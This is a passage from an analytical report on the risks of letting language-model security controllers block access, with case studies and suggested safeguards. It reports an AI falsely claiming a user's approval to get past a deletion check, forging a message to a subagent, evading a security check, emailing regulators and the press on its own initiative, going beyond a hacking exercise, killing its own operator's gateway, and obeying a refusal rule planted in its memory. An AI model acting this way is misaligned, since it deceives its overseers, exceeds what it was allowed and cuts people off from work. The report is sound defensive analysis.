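The employee was using an interface for handling abuse reports. Besides the narrow remedies that the system recommended, it offered "product disablement", which turns off a whole product for an account. The interface allowed this for any account, including the one Cloudflare used to run R2 worldwide. Existing checks prevented employees from accidentally blocking Cloudflare's internal hostnames but didn't cover internal accounts. The production account belonged to the right internal organisation, but the abuse system didn't check that membership before acting.

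Cloudflare immediately changed its administrative interface so that it can't disable products in internal accounts, and removed product disablement from the abuse-review screen until it had better safeguards. It also began longer-term work to register all internal accounts correctly when staff create them, limit the broad action to a small group of senior operators, and require a second person's approval when an investigator wants to go beyond the recommended remedy.

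The phishing report may well have been accurate, and a person made the decision, so better detection or human control would not have prevented the outage. The fault was that someone doing a routine task could take an action thousands of times broader than the task required. An LLM controller with the same tool could cause the same outage at any hour by passing one wrong argument.

### A closed list and checked arguments

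*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, by Koutidis and three colleagues at the security company Clone Systems and the University of Thessaly, describes a system that restricts a language model through the software around it. The model investigates alerts from a company's machines but can't write commands. It picks an action from a closed list: block an address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script that the managing software supplies. For each action it fills in an argument, such as the address or process number.

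The managing software then builds the command from a fixed template, after three checks:

1. The action must be on the list.
2. The argument must have the right form. An address, for example, must match a strict pattern.
3. The finished command may call only approved programs and may not contain special characters that would start a second command.

The system can take only a limited number of actions per cycle and must wait before repeating an action on the same target, which prevents a burst of alerts from causing a burst of blocks. The software also records each command with the model's reasons for it.

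A separate screening layer checks for prompt injection before the alert reaches the model. It uses a second language model call to distinguish log lines that describe an attack from those that contain instructions. A third call checks the answer for confidential data. The researchers tested the screening layer on 200 hostile inputs and 1,000 ordinary log lines. It caught 94.5% of the hostile inputs and wrongly stopped one ordinary line. The unprotected model, when asked to classify the same inputs, recognised 25.0% of the hostile ones.

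Screening raised the median delay from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, and one request in twenty took over 27 seconds. Putting a small, fast model in front cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but the share of hostile inputs caught fell to 58%. A delay of 14 seconds is tolerable for active response but far too long for a system that must approve each login.

An important limit of the 94.5% figure is that all the hostile inputs derive from public collections of jailbreak prompts, inserted into log entries. These prompts ask a model for harmful material, so they look out of place in a log, unlike the repair notes that Pasquini and colleagues got past three filters.

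### Forty-one proposals

The researchers also ran three simulated attacks against the full system, which used a language model with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards. The attacks were password guessing, a reverse shell (a program on the victim's machine that gives the attacker a command line) and the misuse of a valid account. The system proposed 41 actions in response to the 54 alerts. It was in manual mode, so none of them took effect.

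| Attack | Proposals | Mistake | Would the checks stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 36 address blocks | None | No, and they shouldn't |
| Reverse shell | 1 process to kill | Target taken from the wrong field of the alert | Yes, it had the wrong form |
| Misuse of a valid account | 4 address blocks | The model should have disabled the account | No |

The total of 36 correct proposals out of 41 makes the model look more capable than it was, because all 36 came from the easiest attack. For the other two attacks, which produced at least 28 of the alerts, the model made five proposals, all wrong. Several alerts may have concerned the same event, so it didn't necessarily miss 23 chances to act. Still, its only reliable response seems to have been to block the most prominent address in the log.

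Koutidis and colleagues count the four address blocks as contained because the action was on the approved list, and the model could not have run an arbitrary command. But in automatic mode all four blocks would have gone through. The thief would still have had a working password and could have logged in from another address, while the company's records showed a successful response. If the address belonged to a hotel or a mobile network, the block would also have cut off other people using it.

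The check rejected the process number only because it had the wrong form. It would have accepted another process's number if the model had copied that instead. The DNS server that Gong got BlackICE to block and the Cloudflare machine with 40,000 websites both had valid addresses, so a similar check on addresses would have accepted them too.

Checking whether a proposed action makes sense requires information from outside the proposal. The software could require the target to come from a particular field of the alert, which would catch the error with the process. It could look up how many users or sites share an address and refuse a block above some number. It could also limit each type of alert to the actions that make sense for it. An alert about a stolen account could then lead to a suspension or a call to an analyst, but not to an address block alone. These rules remove some of the flexibility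 that makes a language model attractive, but the model can still investigate, which is where it is most useful.

### What belongs on a protected list

Koutidis and colleagues describe no protected list of targets, although one would catch some valid but disastrous arguments. The accidents in Italy and at Cloudflare suggest what to put on it:

- services that nearly everything else depends on, such as DNS servers, login systems and the accounts that run production services;
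- the tools that operators need to notice and undo a block, which for Cloudflare included R2 itself;
- addresses that many parties share, such as those of CDNs;
- the blocking system's own parts. Piracy Shield once blocked an address that Telecom Italia used for the page telling visitors about a block.

The tool that cuts off access has to enforce the allowlist. If the list is only in the model's instructions, a convincing log entry could lead the model to disregard it. The tool also has to compare the list with everything an order would affect. An order to block a range of 256 addresses can include a protected server without naming it, and Cid's injection into DenyHosts showed that a crafted target can bypass an allowlist.

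Protected lists go out of date as services move. An entry may protect an address long after its owner has given it up, while the owner's new address has no protection. Many addresses are missing from the start because, as Sommese and colleagues note, even the operators of critical services may not know everything their services depend on. Those dependencies can also change within minutes. A website under a flooding attack may move behind a company that filters such traffic, and Piracy Shield was blocking 15 addresses belonging to three such companies. A site that moved to one of those companies to escape an attack could therefore become unreachable from Italy. Cloudflare plans to register accounts correctly when staff create them, which addresses part of this problem because protection would no longer depend on someone remembering to add a label.

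Even a complete and current exemption list gives attackers somewhere to hide. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield* reports a source's claim that, after the February 2024 accident, Piracy Shield would no longer block any Cloudflare address. TorrentFreak could not confirm this, but if it was true, a pirate could escape address blocks by becoming a Cloudflare customer. Inside a company, the equivalent is an administrator's account that the controller may never disable, which is the account an intruder would most want. This may be one reason Microsoft advises customers against exemptions.

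Operators can reduce the risk by protecting a target from only some actions. Piracy Shield could refuse to block a CDN's IP address and still block the domain name of the pirate site behind it. A controller that may not disable an administrator's account could still end the account's open sessions and require a new login with a second factor, which would stop a thief who has only the password. If no narrower action is enough, the system can send the order to a person for approval, as in Cloudflare's plan for a second approval.

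## Cut-offs that no rule called for

An IPS blocks traffic only on grounds that its operator configured. Those grounds may be bad, as when BlackICE blocked a DNS server over forged trinoo packets, but somebody chose them and an auditor can read them. Detectors that learn what is normal on a network are a partial exception, because nobody specifies in advance what will count as abnormal. An engineer still decides what they measure, though, so a device that counts connections per minute cannot block a finance director on suspicion of falsifying the accounts.

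An LLM controller may read emails and documents as well as logs, and in training it learned much about fraud and public safety that isn't in its instructions. It can therefore cut off someone, possibly its own operator, for a reason that no rule mentions.

### Claude Opus 4 and the falsified trial

In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a system card (a report on the testing of a new model) for Claude Opus 4. It described what the model did in test scenarios when three conditions came together:

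- the simulated users were doing something seriously wrong;
- the model had access to a command line;
- the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, contained a phrase such as "take initiative" or "act boldly".

Under these conditions the model often took drastic action, including locking users out of systems and sending bulk emails to journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic did not count the lock-outs, and the only example it printed is an email.

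In that example, the model managed information for a fictional pharmaceutical company. A simulated user asked it a simple question only loosely related to what followed. While looking into the question, the model found documents showing that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events in a drug trial from the US medicines regulator and then destroy the original data. Before the user could intervene, the model emailed a summary to the regulator and the health department's inspector general, and copied in the financial regulator's whistleblower address and a news organisation. The system prompt had told it to follow its conscience even when that conflicted with routine procedures. Subtler prompts led to similar but somewhat less extreme actions.

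Anthropic judged such intervention "perhaps appropriate in principle" but said it may misfire if the model has incomplete or misleading information. It advised users to be careful with prompts that invite initiative, and said the behaviour was not new. A classifier searched 414 audit conversations per model for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested, and flagged 58 for Opus 4, 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Sonnet 4. Opus 4 was only moderately more prone to such actions than the older models, though its cases were often more extreme. Anthropic's staff had compiled the scenarios to look for problems, so the counts are useful for comparing models but not for predicting how often this would happen in an ordinary office.

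The drug-trial scenario also can't show whether the model would lock out the right people, because the fraud was real in the story. Serious fraud is rare in a real company, so the base-rate problem applies here too. A controller that seldom misjudges an innocent employee may still lock out more innocent people than culprits. Anyone who wants a colleague locked out could also leave an incriminating memo where the model will find it, and a filter for prompt injection would not catch the memo.

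### What newer models do

Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns related behaviour, such as acting without permission or getting around an approval step, rather than lock-outs. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was more often "overly agentic" than its predecessor when operating a computer, though not enough to affect the decision to release it. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique posted on a forum, says this involved collecting login tokens, sending unauthorised emails and taking risky steps without asking. It objects that Anthropic catalogued these actions without investigating what in training produced them, and that the company's remedy, changing its coding agent's prompt, did not work when the model used a graphical interface.

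The most serious case came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network with internet access switched on and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The model had an offensive task, so this rate doesn't carry over to a defender. But the case shows that a recent model can go beyond its intended targets when nothing in its surroundings stops it.

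Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, gives the most detail. An investigator model ran about 4,100 sessions designed to provoke bad behaviour, and a judge model scored the results. Mythos 5.1 was much less likely than recent models to ignore explicit constraints. It was slightly more willing than Claude Opus 5 to act without required human approval, and more willing to accept claims of authority that it could not verify. The audit scored whistleblowing and reckless tool use but had no separate score for locking people out.

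Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, an experiment needed computing power that another job was using. Deletions required the user's explicit approval, and the model got past this check by quoting the user as saying "Bypass limit for deletes please", which the user had never written.

Opus 4 had acted against its users on ethical grounds, whereas these models were mostly bypassing obstacles to finish the tasks they were given. Anthropic likewise interprets the approval results as weak evidence of overeagerness rather than of a general drive for control. Overeagerness may be the more common danger with an LLM controller, because its task is to contain attacks and a legitimate user's access can easily look like an obstacle to that.

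### The OpenClaw outage

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own machines and direct through chat messages. It can run commands with extensive privileges. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming OpenClaw*, describe a case in which a user told it that a suspicious crawler had been detected and asked it to remove the risk. The agent proceeded as follows:

1. It listed the machine's network connections and picked out two suspicious addresses, one of which was making repeated remote-login connections. It also noticed that its own gateway, the program connecting it to the user, required no authentication and was open to the network.
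2. It tried to block both addresses with the Linux firewall tool iptables. The tool was not installed, and the machine's other firewall service was inactive.
3. It tried to edit the gateway's configuration so that the gateway would require authentication and accept only local connections. The file lay outside the folder in which the agent could write, so the edit failed.
4. It tried to restart the gateway. The system's service manager could not find it, so the agent killed the running process and attempted to start it again by hand.

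The gateway went down before the agent had finished its reply, and the user could no longer reach the web interface. The agent never managed to change the firewall or block either address, so the only access it cut off was the operator's. The restart probably served no purpose, since the agent had failed to write the new settings.

A conventional response script would probably have stopped with an error at the second step. OpenClaw tried something else after each failure, and its last attempt was the most drastic. This persistence is much of what makes an agent useful. Deng and colleagues rightly point out that a monitor checking one command at a time would find a reasonable purpose for each.

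The description of the request as a basic diagnostic one is less convincing. The user had asked the agent to "completely eliminate" the risk, with "no need for confirmation". A human engineer with those orders would also have felt entitled to change the firewall, though hardly to take down the system. As with "act boldly" in Anthropic's tests, a vague instruction from the operator took the place of the list of permitted grounds that an IPS has.

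The case looks like a demonstration rather than an incident at a company. Deng and colleagues don't describe the server or anyone who depended on it, and the paper's other case studies are attacks they staged. The outage itself seems to have been real, though, since they refer to a production system and cite the agent's session logs.

### Whether to let the model judge

The argument for letting a model cut off access on its own grounds is that rules cover only what somebody foresaw. Canale's tuned rules, for instance, missed most attacks of newer types. No signature describes a manager who is about to delete trial data, or an administrator who starts copying customer records the week before leaving for a competitor. If the controller can suspend an account only for reasons on a list, it can't suspend either of theirs.

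The same discretion lets a model leave access in place, as it could after reading the payroll clerk's support ticket. An operator who removes all discretion to prevent surprising cut-offs will again get the wrong cut-offs that fixed rules predictably produce. Companies also give human security staff similar discretion without listing every reason for which they may act.

They can, however, question those staff, and they usually employ few enough to know how each one behaves. A model's grounds are harder to establish beforehand because they depend on the system prompt and on whatever the model has read, including its own stored notes. Deng and colleagues got OpenClaw to add a false rule to its memory file, telling it to refuse any request containing "C++". In a later session, the agent refused a harmless request for a simple program. An auditor who had approved the agent's original instructions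 would not have known about the new rule.

Testing helps less than it would with a firewall rule. If a controller locked somebody out for a reason of its own in one case in 10,000, a test on 4,100 randomly chosen cases would have about a two-in-three chance of missing it. On a network with 1,000 cases a day, such a lockout would happen about every ten days. Testers can improve the odds by choosing scenarios likely to provoke such behaviour, as Anthropic does, but Anthropic accepts that some behaviours are too rare to characterise in any feasible number of sessions.

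Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post from November (cheema, 2026), highlights a figure in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings from inside the model linked its awareness of being tested to a choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little indication of the effect's size or direction. A controller that showed restraint in the audit might show more or less of it on a live network.

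An operator also learns less from the log when a model blocks an address than when a fixed rule does. With a fixed rule, the log names the rule that caused the block. With a model, it contains the model's explanation, which can be false, as the invented approval for the deletion shows. Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains, which it takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

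### What limits on authority can do

An operator can limit a controller's grounds for acting, its targets, or its power to act at all. How well any of these limits works depends largely on whether it is an instruction to the model or part of the software around it.

An operator might allow suspensions only for stolen credentials. If the prompt states this limit, the model will probably follow it most of the time, given how Mythos 5.1 handled explicit constraints. The operator could also build the limit into the suspension tool, but it could still fail if the tool only requires the model to enter a reason. A model that suspects fraud might enter "stolen credentials", just as Fable 5.1 entered an approval that nobody had given. The tool needs evidence from a source the model cannot write to. This could be an alert from a separate detector for stolen credentials, or a button that only the user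 can press to give approval.

Anthropic's monitoring supports this distinction. In one instance, Fable 5.1 started a second agent and began its message to that agent with a claim that the human user had sent it. In another, it rewrote a command so that a malfunctioning security check would not recognise it, and in a third it tried to launch an agent with permission checks switched off. A separate safeguard that screens the model's commands blocked all three. The deletion check did not stop the model because it accepted text that the model supplied.

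Weak barriers may even lead models to try to get past them. When Anthropic gave its models computer tasks behind a login screen but no password, every model it tested tried to obtain or guess credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 went on to more serious tampering in about 20% of runs. Anthropic traced the behavior to training tasks that had rewarded it and temporarily removed about half of its computer-use environments from future training. Until such changes are shown to work, an operator should assume that a controller may try any account whose password it can guess.

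Limits on targets can keep a controller from suspending administrators or its own operator, but only if it can't cut them off in some other way. Restricting the controller to a fixed list of actions helps, because a controller with a command line can get around a list of protected accounts in many ways. Even then, the list of protected targets has to include whatever the protected people depend on. OpenClaw, for example, disconnected its user by killing a process, without touching the user's account.

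Deng and colleagues propose checking the whole plan as well as each command. A second model would compare the plan with what the user originally wanted, conventional software would enforce fixed prohibitions, and a person would have to authorise irreversible or highly privileged steps. They report no tests of this design. The second model might well have approved the OpenClaw plan, because the user had asked for a risk to be eliminated completely and without confirmation. A fixed rule against stopping the gateway would have prevented the outage whatever the user had asked for.

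The most restrictive option is to let the model report but not act, as in some of Shah's trials. This gives up the speed that companies want from automatic containment. The operator also has to specify who receives the reports, because a report to an outside party can lead that party to cut someone off, as the Tor relay operators found. The model in the pharmaceutical scenario only sent reports, but it chose to send them to regulators and a news organisation.

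Limits enforced by the software remove part of the risk, and not just its most visible examples, because they hold however strongly the evidence or the model's training favors crossing them. The model still has discretion within the limits, and a cut-off it makes for its own reasons can look like any other entry in the log. For example, if an approved suspension needs a detector's alert, the model may still act on that alert for one employee and dismiss the same alert for another.

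A model can also keep people out without using any tools, just as OpenClaw needed none to refuse the request for a C++ program. If an LLM controller also handles requests to restore access, it can leave someone locked out by refusing, and a list of permitted actions won't prevent that, so the operator needs a way to lift a block without going through the model.

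## How a wrong block spreads and how it is undone

To lift a wrong block, an operator has to find it and then reach the equipment that enforces it. In each of two well-documented outages, an order spread before anyone noticed it was wrong, then broke the connections engineers needed to withdraw it. Neither outage involved a language model, but in both, many machines accepted the same order from one source. Companies that use LLM controllers may similarly all depend on one model.

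### CenturyLink, August 2020

Routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. Neighbouring routers do this over an open connection called a session. Flowspec, an extension of BGP, sends filtering rules through the same sessions, so an operator can block a flood of hostile traffic across a whole network almost at once, without logging in to each router.

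On Sunday 30 August 2020 CenturyLink, one of the world's largest carriers of internet traffic, used Flowspec for a routine job. A customer had asked it to block traffic from one IP address, according to Medina and Kesavan, in *CenturyLink / Level 3 Outage Analysis*. The outage probably developed like this:

1. The rule went out with wildcards, which match anything, in place of the unwanted address.
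2. CenturyLink's filters for faulty rules let it through.
3. Flowspec carried the rule to routers across the network, where it broke their BGP sessions.
4. Each router then dropped the rule, because a Flowspec rule lasts only as long as the session that delivered it.
5. The router opened new sessions, worked through its list of rules again, reached the faulty one and lost the sessions again.

The loop in the last two steps is a reconstruction. Cloudflare's chief executive proposed it in *August 30th 2020* (Prince, 2020) to explain why BGP updates worldwide stayed far above normal throughout the outage. Updates usually total 1.5 to 2 megabytes every 15 minutes, but they rose to more than 26. Medina and Kesavan describe the same loop, but CenturyLink has not published the router logs that could confirm it.

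btw.media summarises CenturyLink's formal report on why the filters failed. The staff interface should have refused wildcards, but a fault between the interface and the network equipment produced one anyway. A second filter should have stopped any rule that blocked several addresses. The way the wildcard was written made this filter treat the rule as covering a single address. The two checks may have shared a mistaken assumption about how rules look, in which case a third check of the same kind would not have helped. A check that worked out which packets the finished rule would match, and compared them with the customer's request, probably would have.

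The outage began at 10:04 UTC. By the same account, engineers identified the rule nearly four hours later, at about 14:00, blocked it at 14:14, and had the network stable by 15:10. Prince suspected that the rule and the overload made it hard for CenturyLink's staff to log in to their own routers.

Other networks couldn't simply route around the failure. A company that wants traffic to avoid a carrier normally withdraws its routes from that carrier, but CenturyLink kept announcing routes its customers had withdrawn. ThousandEyes, the monitoring company where Medina and Kesavan worked, shut down its connection to CenturyLink, but this had no effect. In the mailing-list thread *Major Level3 (CenturyLink) Issues* (2020), one network operator thought these stuck routes did more damage than the Flowspec rule, and complained that the formal report ignored them.

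### McAfee, April 2010

McAfee's antivirus software compared files with a list of virus descriptions, which the company updated almost daily. The update of 21 April 2010, number 5958, described the virus W32/Wecorl.a so loosely that the description also matched svchost.exe, a part of Windows that runs many of the system's services. On computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, the software quarantined or deleted that file, and the machines restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections.

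Bruneau (2010) explained the same day, in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, why this was so hard to reverse. Companies distributed updates through a central tool, ePolicy Orchestrator, which appeared to have sped up the spread. The tool could not deliver the correction because the affected machines were off the network. A technician had to start each one in safe mode, copy in a corrected file and, if necessary, restore svchost.exe. One administrator found a shortcut for machines that still had svchost.exe, a startup script that fetched the correction during a restart.

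InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup* reports that the update hit 50,000 computers at one multinational company, and that a third of Rhode Island's hospitals stopped treating emergency patients who had no trauma injuries. Each repair took about 30 minutes of manual work, according to an estimate in IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*. At that rate, repairing 50,000 computers would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one technician. McAfee said the update affected less than 0.5% of its business customers.

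McAfee removed the update from its corporate download servers that day (Krebs on Security, 2010). *Follow-up* (2010), 404 Tech Support's account of a briefing by a McAfee engineer, reports that the company had no quick way to recall the copies on other servers. A colleague of the engineer had changed McAfee's test environment to match a defence customer's, and nobody had changed it back before the release, so the tests missed the fault. McAfee's planned remedies included a protected list of critical system files.

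### Copies of one model

Every machine that ran the faulty test on the same file got the same wrong answer. Copies of a language model are less uniform because they process different logs and their output is usually partly random, so two copies may give different answers in a close case. But if the model has a 95% chance of misclassifying some harmless event, nearly every copy will misclassify it. A prompt injection that works on one copy will probably work on others, and a bad update from the developer can reach all of them.

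Suppose 1,000 companies use the same payment service, and each company's controller has a 0.1% chance per day of wrongly blocking it. If the errors are independent, about one company a day loses the service, and ten losing it on the same day would be extraordinary. If the controllers always err together, no company loses the service for nearly three years on average, and then all 1,000 lose it at once. Both cases average one wrong block a day, but no vendor has enough support staff to handle the second.

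*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument. For a broad class of risk measures, adding more agents does not dilute the risk from their shared model. Agents that use different models can still fail together if the same conditions make them all react more strongly, as news of a worldwide attack might.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%. Two closely related Llama models agreed on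 97% of their shared errors. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably weak, so shared error explains only part of the difference. Still, if one company's controller wrongly locks someone out, other companies' controllers may do the same.

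The closest evidence on copies of a single model comes from earlier work cited by Kim and colleagues. In that work, Wu and colleagues found that the code a model wrote varied less than the code it had learned from, and that making its word choices more random did not solve this.

Other comparisons find shared errors too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents, using 23 models, wrote 48 versions of the same program. Many versions failed in the same places. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. These correlations exaggerate the similarity because each error is the forecast minus the outcome. The outcome is the same for all three models, so even unrelated forecasts would have correlated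 errors.

An operator might ask a second model to approve each cut-off. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested what makes a second model useful, using 38 models and ten sets of questions. They measured how different two models were by compressing their answers to open-ended questions into one file, which is smaller when the answers share patterns. The most different pairs, about a fifth of the total, had about half as many shared errors as the most similar pairs after correction for chance, though still more than chance would produce. Differences in the meaning of the answers were almost useless for predicting shared errors. A second model may therefore add little protection even if its answers look different from the first model's.

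None of these studies tested models that order cut-offs, so the size of the effect in a security product is unknown. But nothing in them supports treating a second copy of the same model as an independent check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise warns that agents running on the same model share blind spots and correct each other less. It cites a study by Barrak in which later agents fixed only a small fraction of the errors passed on by earlier ones.

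### From a timer to a backup

Some mistakes are much easier to reverse than others. The table lists common cut-offs, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Cut-off | What restores access | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Timed address block | The timer | Lost orders and undelivered email |
| Disabled account | An administrator whose own account works | Missed work and stopped background jobs |
| Isolated machine | A release command, or a visit if the machine can't receive one | Interrupted jobs and outdated files |
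| Revoked key | A new key in every program that used the old one | Failures in programs that nobody remembered |
| Deleted data | A backup | Loss of everything newer than the backup |

The order can change with circumstances. A company that replaces keys automatically may recover from a revocation in seconds, but recovery is far harder when someone has to visit each of 50,000 machines.

The damage a block does depends on its target as well as on the type of action. In the KTH experiment, Nyberg and colleagues at first let the defender remove user accounts. The attacker usually took over root, the account that controls the whole machine, and removing root broke the machine, so the team dropped the action. The defender's commands also failed at times because a queue was full, while the software treated them as successful. A command to lift a block can fail in the same way, and checking that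 the person can log in again would catch this. When a technical mishap wiped the entire test network, the team recovered it from stored snapshots but had to restore the latest additions by hand.

Restoring access doesn't undo the harm done in the meantime. If a controller suspends the payroll clerk's access on the day salaries are due and restores it the next morning, everyone is still paid late. After CenturyLink's fix, some customers had to reset their own equipment or BGP sessions, according to a company notice quoted in Ullrich's *CenturyLink Outage Causing Internet Wide Problems* (2020). Qrator's *(Yet another one) CenturyLink BGP incident and the blinking Internet* (2020) mentions that players in the final of an online Chess Olympiad lost their connections during the outage, and that India and Russia shared the gold medal. McAfee offered to reimburse customers for reasonable repair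 costs, but apparently not for lost business.

Restored services can also fail again. During Cloudflare's own Flowspec outage, more than seven years before CenturyLink's, some data centres came back early, received the whole network's traffic and failed under the load, according to Cloudflare's *Today's Outage Post Mortem*. An operator who lifts thousands of blocks at once could cause a similar rush as every program tries to reconnect, so lifting them in batches may be safer.

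A block is hardest to undo when it locks out the people who could lift it. This happened to Cloudflare's staff in 2025, when the tool for restarting the R2 storage service turned out to depend on R2. An LLM controller could lock out an administrator by suspending their account, isolating their laptop or disabling the company's login system.

The usual precaution is to keep a second way in. Operators can reach routers through a separate management network that customer traffic never uses. For accounts, they can keep an emergency login outside the normal login system, store its password offline, and give the controller no permission to change the account. Such an account is also valuable to an intruder, so every use should raise an alarm. Someone also has to test it regularly.

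The people who lose access also need a separate way to report the problem. According to btw.media, many CenturyLink customers could not report the outage because the phone lines were overloaded and the customer portal was also affected. McAfee's main support forum went down under the traffic. If a controller suspends an employee's account, the employee can't use it to complain.

### How long a block should last

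The firewall in the base-rate example wrongly blocked 1,000 sessions a day. The access that people lose is the number of wrong blocks multiplied by how long each lasts:

- 1,000 blocks × 24 hours = 24,000 hours lost per day
- 1,000 blocks × 15 minutes = 250 hours lost per day

About 1,000 wrong blocks are in force at any moment if each block lasts a day, and about ten if each lasts 15 minutes. The shorter time limit cuts the harm by a factor of 96 with the same detector. To get the same reduction with day-long blocks, the detector's false positive rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.001%.

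Short blocks also let real attackers return sooner. Under a rule that blocks an address after five failed logins, a password guesser gets five tries a day if blocks last a day, and up to about 480 if they last 15 minutes. Even at that rate, trying a million passwords would take more than five years. An attacker with thousands of addresses could go much faster, but day-long blocks on single addresses wouldn't stop that attacker either. An infected machine should stay isolated long enough for someone to inspect it, because the malware is still there when a timed block ends.

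The 250-hour figure holds only if the cause does not return. A phone that keeps trying an old password will trigger a new block as soon as the last one ends. An attacker can also renew a block deliberately. With Norton's firewall, two forged packets every half hour kept a block in place. With 15-minute blocks, an attacker needs to trigger only 96 a day to keep the victim blocked. Some tools block repeat offenders for longer, which makes the problem worse when the offences are forged.

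A waiting period for each target limits such renewals. Once a block on an address has expired, the tool refuses to block that address again for, say, an hour, unless it has better evidence or a person orders it. A real attacker may get through during that hour, so the tool should alert someone when it refuses a block. The firewall or account system has to run the timers for both the block and the waiting period. If the model runs them, it can extend a block after wrongly classifying an attack as ongoing.

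### Limiting how far a mistake can spread

Koutidis and colleagues' system builds commands from a closed list and combines waiting periods with a limit on actions per cycle. If a tool accepts at most ten blocks an hour, a controller can't make more than 240 wrong ones a day, however inaccurate its decisions are.

An hourly ceiling also limits the defence. In the earlier worm example, 20,000 hostile sessions would reach it almost immediately. An attacker could also use it up with decoys before starting the real attack. The system should therefore bring in a human operator when it reaches the ceiling, since this means either a large attack or a faulty controller.

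The ceiling has to count the people or machines affected as well as the number of block orders. A single rule caused CenturyLink's outage, and Piracy Shield cut off Google Drive with one ticket. A ceiling inside each company also can't stop the same error from occurring at 1,000 companies, because each may make only one wrong block. Only the vendor could notice that hundreds of controllers had suddenly blocked the same payment service. It could then pause further blocks, though this would leave customers less protected if the attack were real.

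In a staged release, a change goes first to a few machines, which are monitored before it goes further. After the 2010 accident, McAfee's customers asked for an automatic version that would hold each update on test machines for perhaps four hours. McAfee suggested that customers delay updates, which led 404 Tech Support to ask what would happen if everybody did. Some machines have to receive each update first, and a vendor can choose which ones and monitor them closely.

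The test group has to include at least one machine that the change will break. If a fault affects one machine in 200, a random group needs about 600 machines for a 95% chance of including one. A group chosen to cover the common configurations can be much smaller. For an LLM controller, the changes to stage include new model versions, prompts and tools. Staging them will catch frequent errors but may miss one that depends on a rare event.

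Operators can't delay an emergency rule for four hours, but they can still send it to a few routers first. If CenturyLink's rule broke sessions as soon as a router applied it, even a one-minute trial might have revealed the problem.

Many routers can also apply a change that reverts unless someone confirms it. The router saves its old configuration, applies the new one and starts a timer, often set to ten minutes. If the change has cut the engineer off, no confirmation arrives and the router restores the old configuration when the timer runs out. The router needs no outside help to do this, so it can recover even when the network is down.

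CenturyLink's routers apparently did something similar by accident, dropping the faulty rule whenever their sessions ended, but the network sent them the rule again. An automatic reversal therefore has to happen where the order originates as well as on the devices that received it. With an LLM controller, the confirmation also has to come from outside the model, for example from an employee or from a test program that logs in the way employees do.

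### Limits in a large cloud network

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, June 2026) describes a system that combines several of these limits. Malik works on networking for Microsoft's Azure cloud. The system uses AI agents to repair faults in a large provider's routers, switches and firewalls. One agent classifies the incident, a second plans the repair, a third carries it out and a fourth checks the result.

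Before any repair, the software works out which services and customers a failed repair would affect, whether spare equipment could take over, and whether other work in progress would add to the damage. If the possible damage exceeds a set limit, the software blocks the repair and calls an engineer. It also limits how often the agents may act and how many devices they may affect at once. It saves each device's configuration before changing it, and restores the old one if the final check fails or the network's health drops below a threshold.

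Another safeguard is a circuit breaker, which reduces the agents' authority when they fail too often. If they repeatedly fail at one type of incident, they lose some independence for that type. If failures rise across all types, the system can go back to only giving advice. Malik does not mention expiry or a waiting period per target, perhaps because a repair, unlike a block, is usually meant to last.

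According to Malik, the system resolves over 90% of well-understood faults without help, in minutes rather than the hours people took. It acts needlessly in less than 5% of cases, none of which visibly affected customers. No action caused more disruption than the software had predicted. These results from a live network are encouraging, but Malik does not say how many incidents or actions they cover, and, as with simulation mode, a record without errors is weak evidence unless it is long.

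Most of the limits would hold even if the model's judgement were poor, because ordinary software can count actions, look up dependencies and restore a saved configuration. Other parts of the design rely on the model. Agents pass a case to people when their confidence is low, which doesn't help when the model is confidently wrong. Critical decisions require several calls to a model to agree, which can filter out random errors but may miss an error the model makes consistently.

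Malik also requires every action to be reversible. Under that rule, a security controller could block addresses and suspend accounts but not delete files, and it might not be allowed to revoke keys.

Automatic rollback is riskier in security than in repair work. When a network gets worse after a repair, it is reasonable to suspect the repair. But after a correct block, an attacker could flood the same service from elsewhere until the software attributed the problem to the block and lifted it. Rollback should therefore depend on measurements that an outsider can't easily influence, such as whether a test account inside the company can still log in.

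## Acting with and without human review

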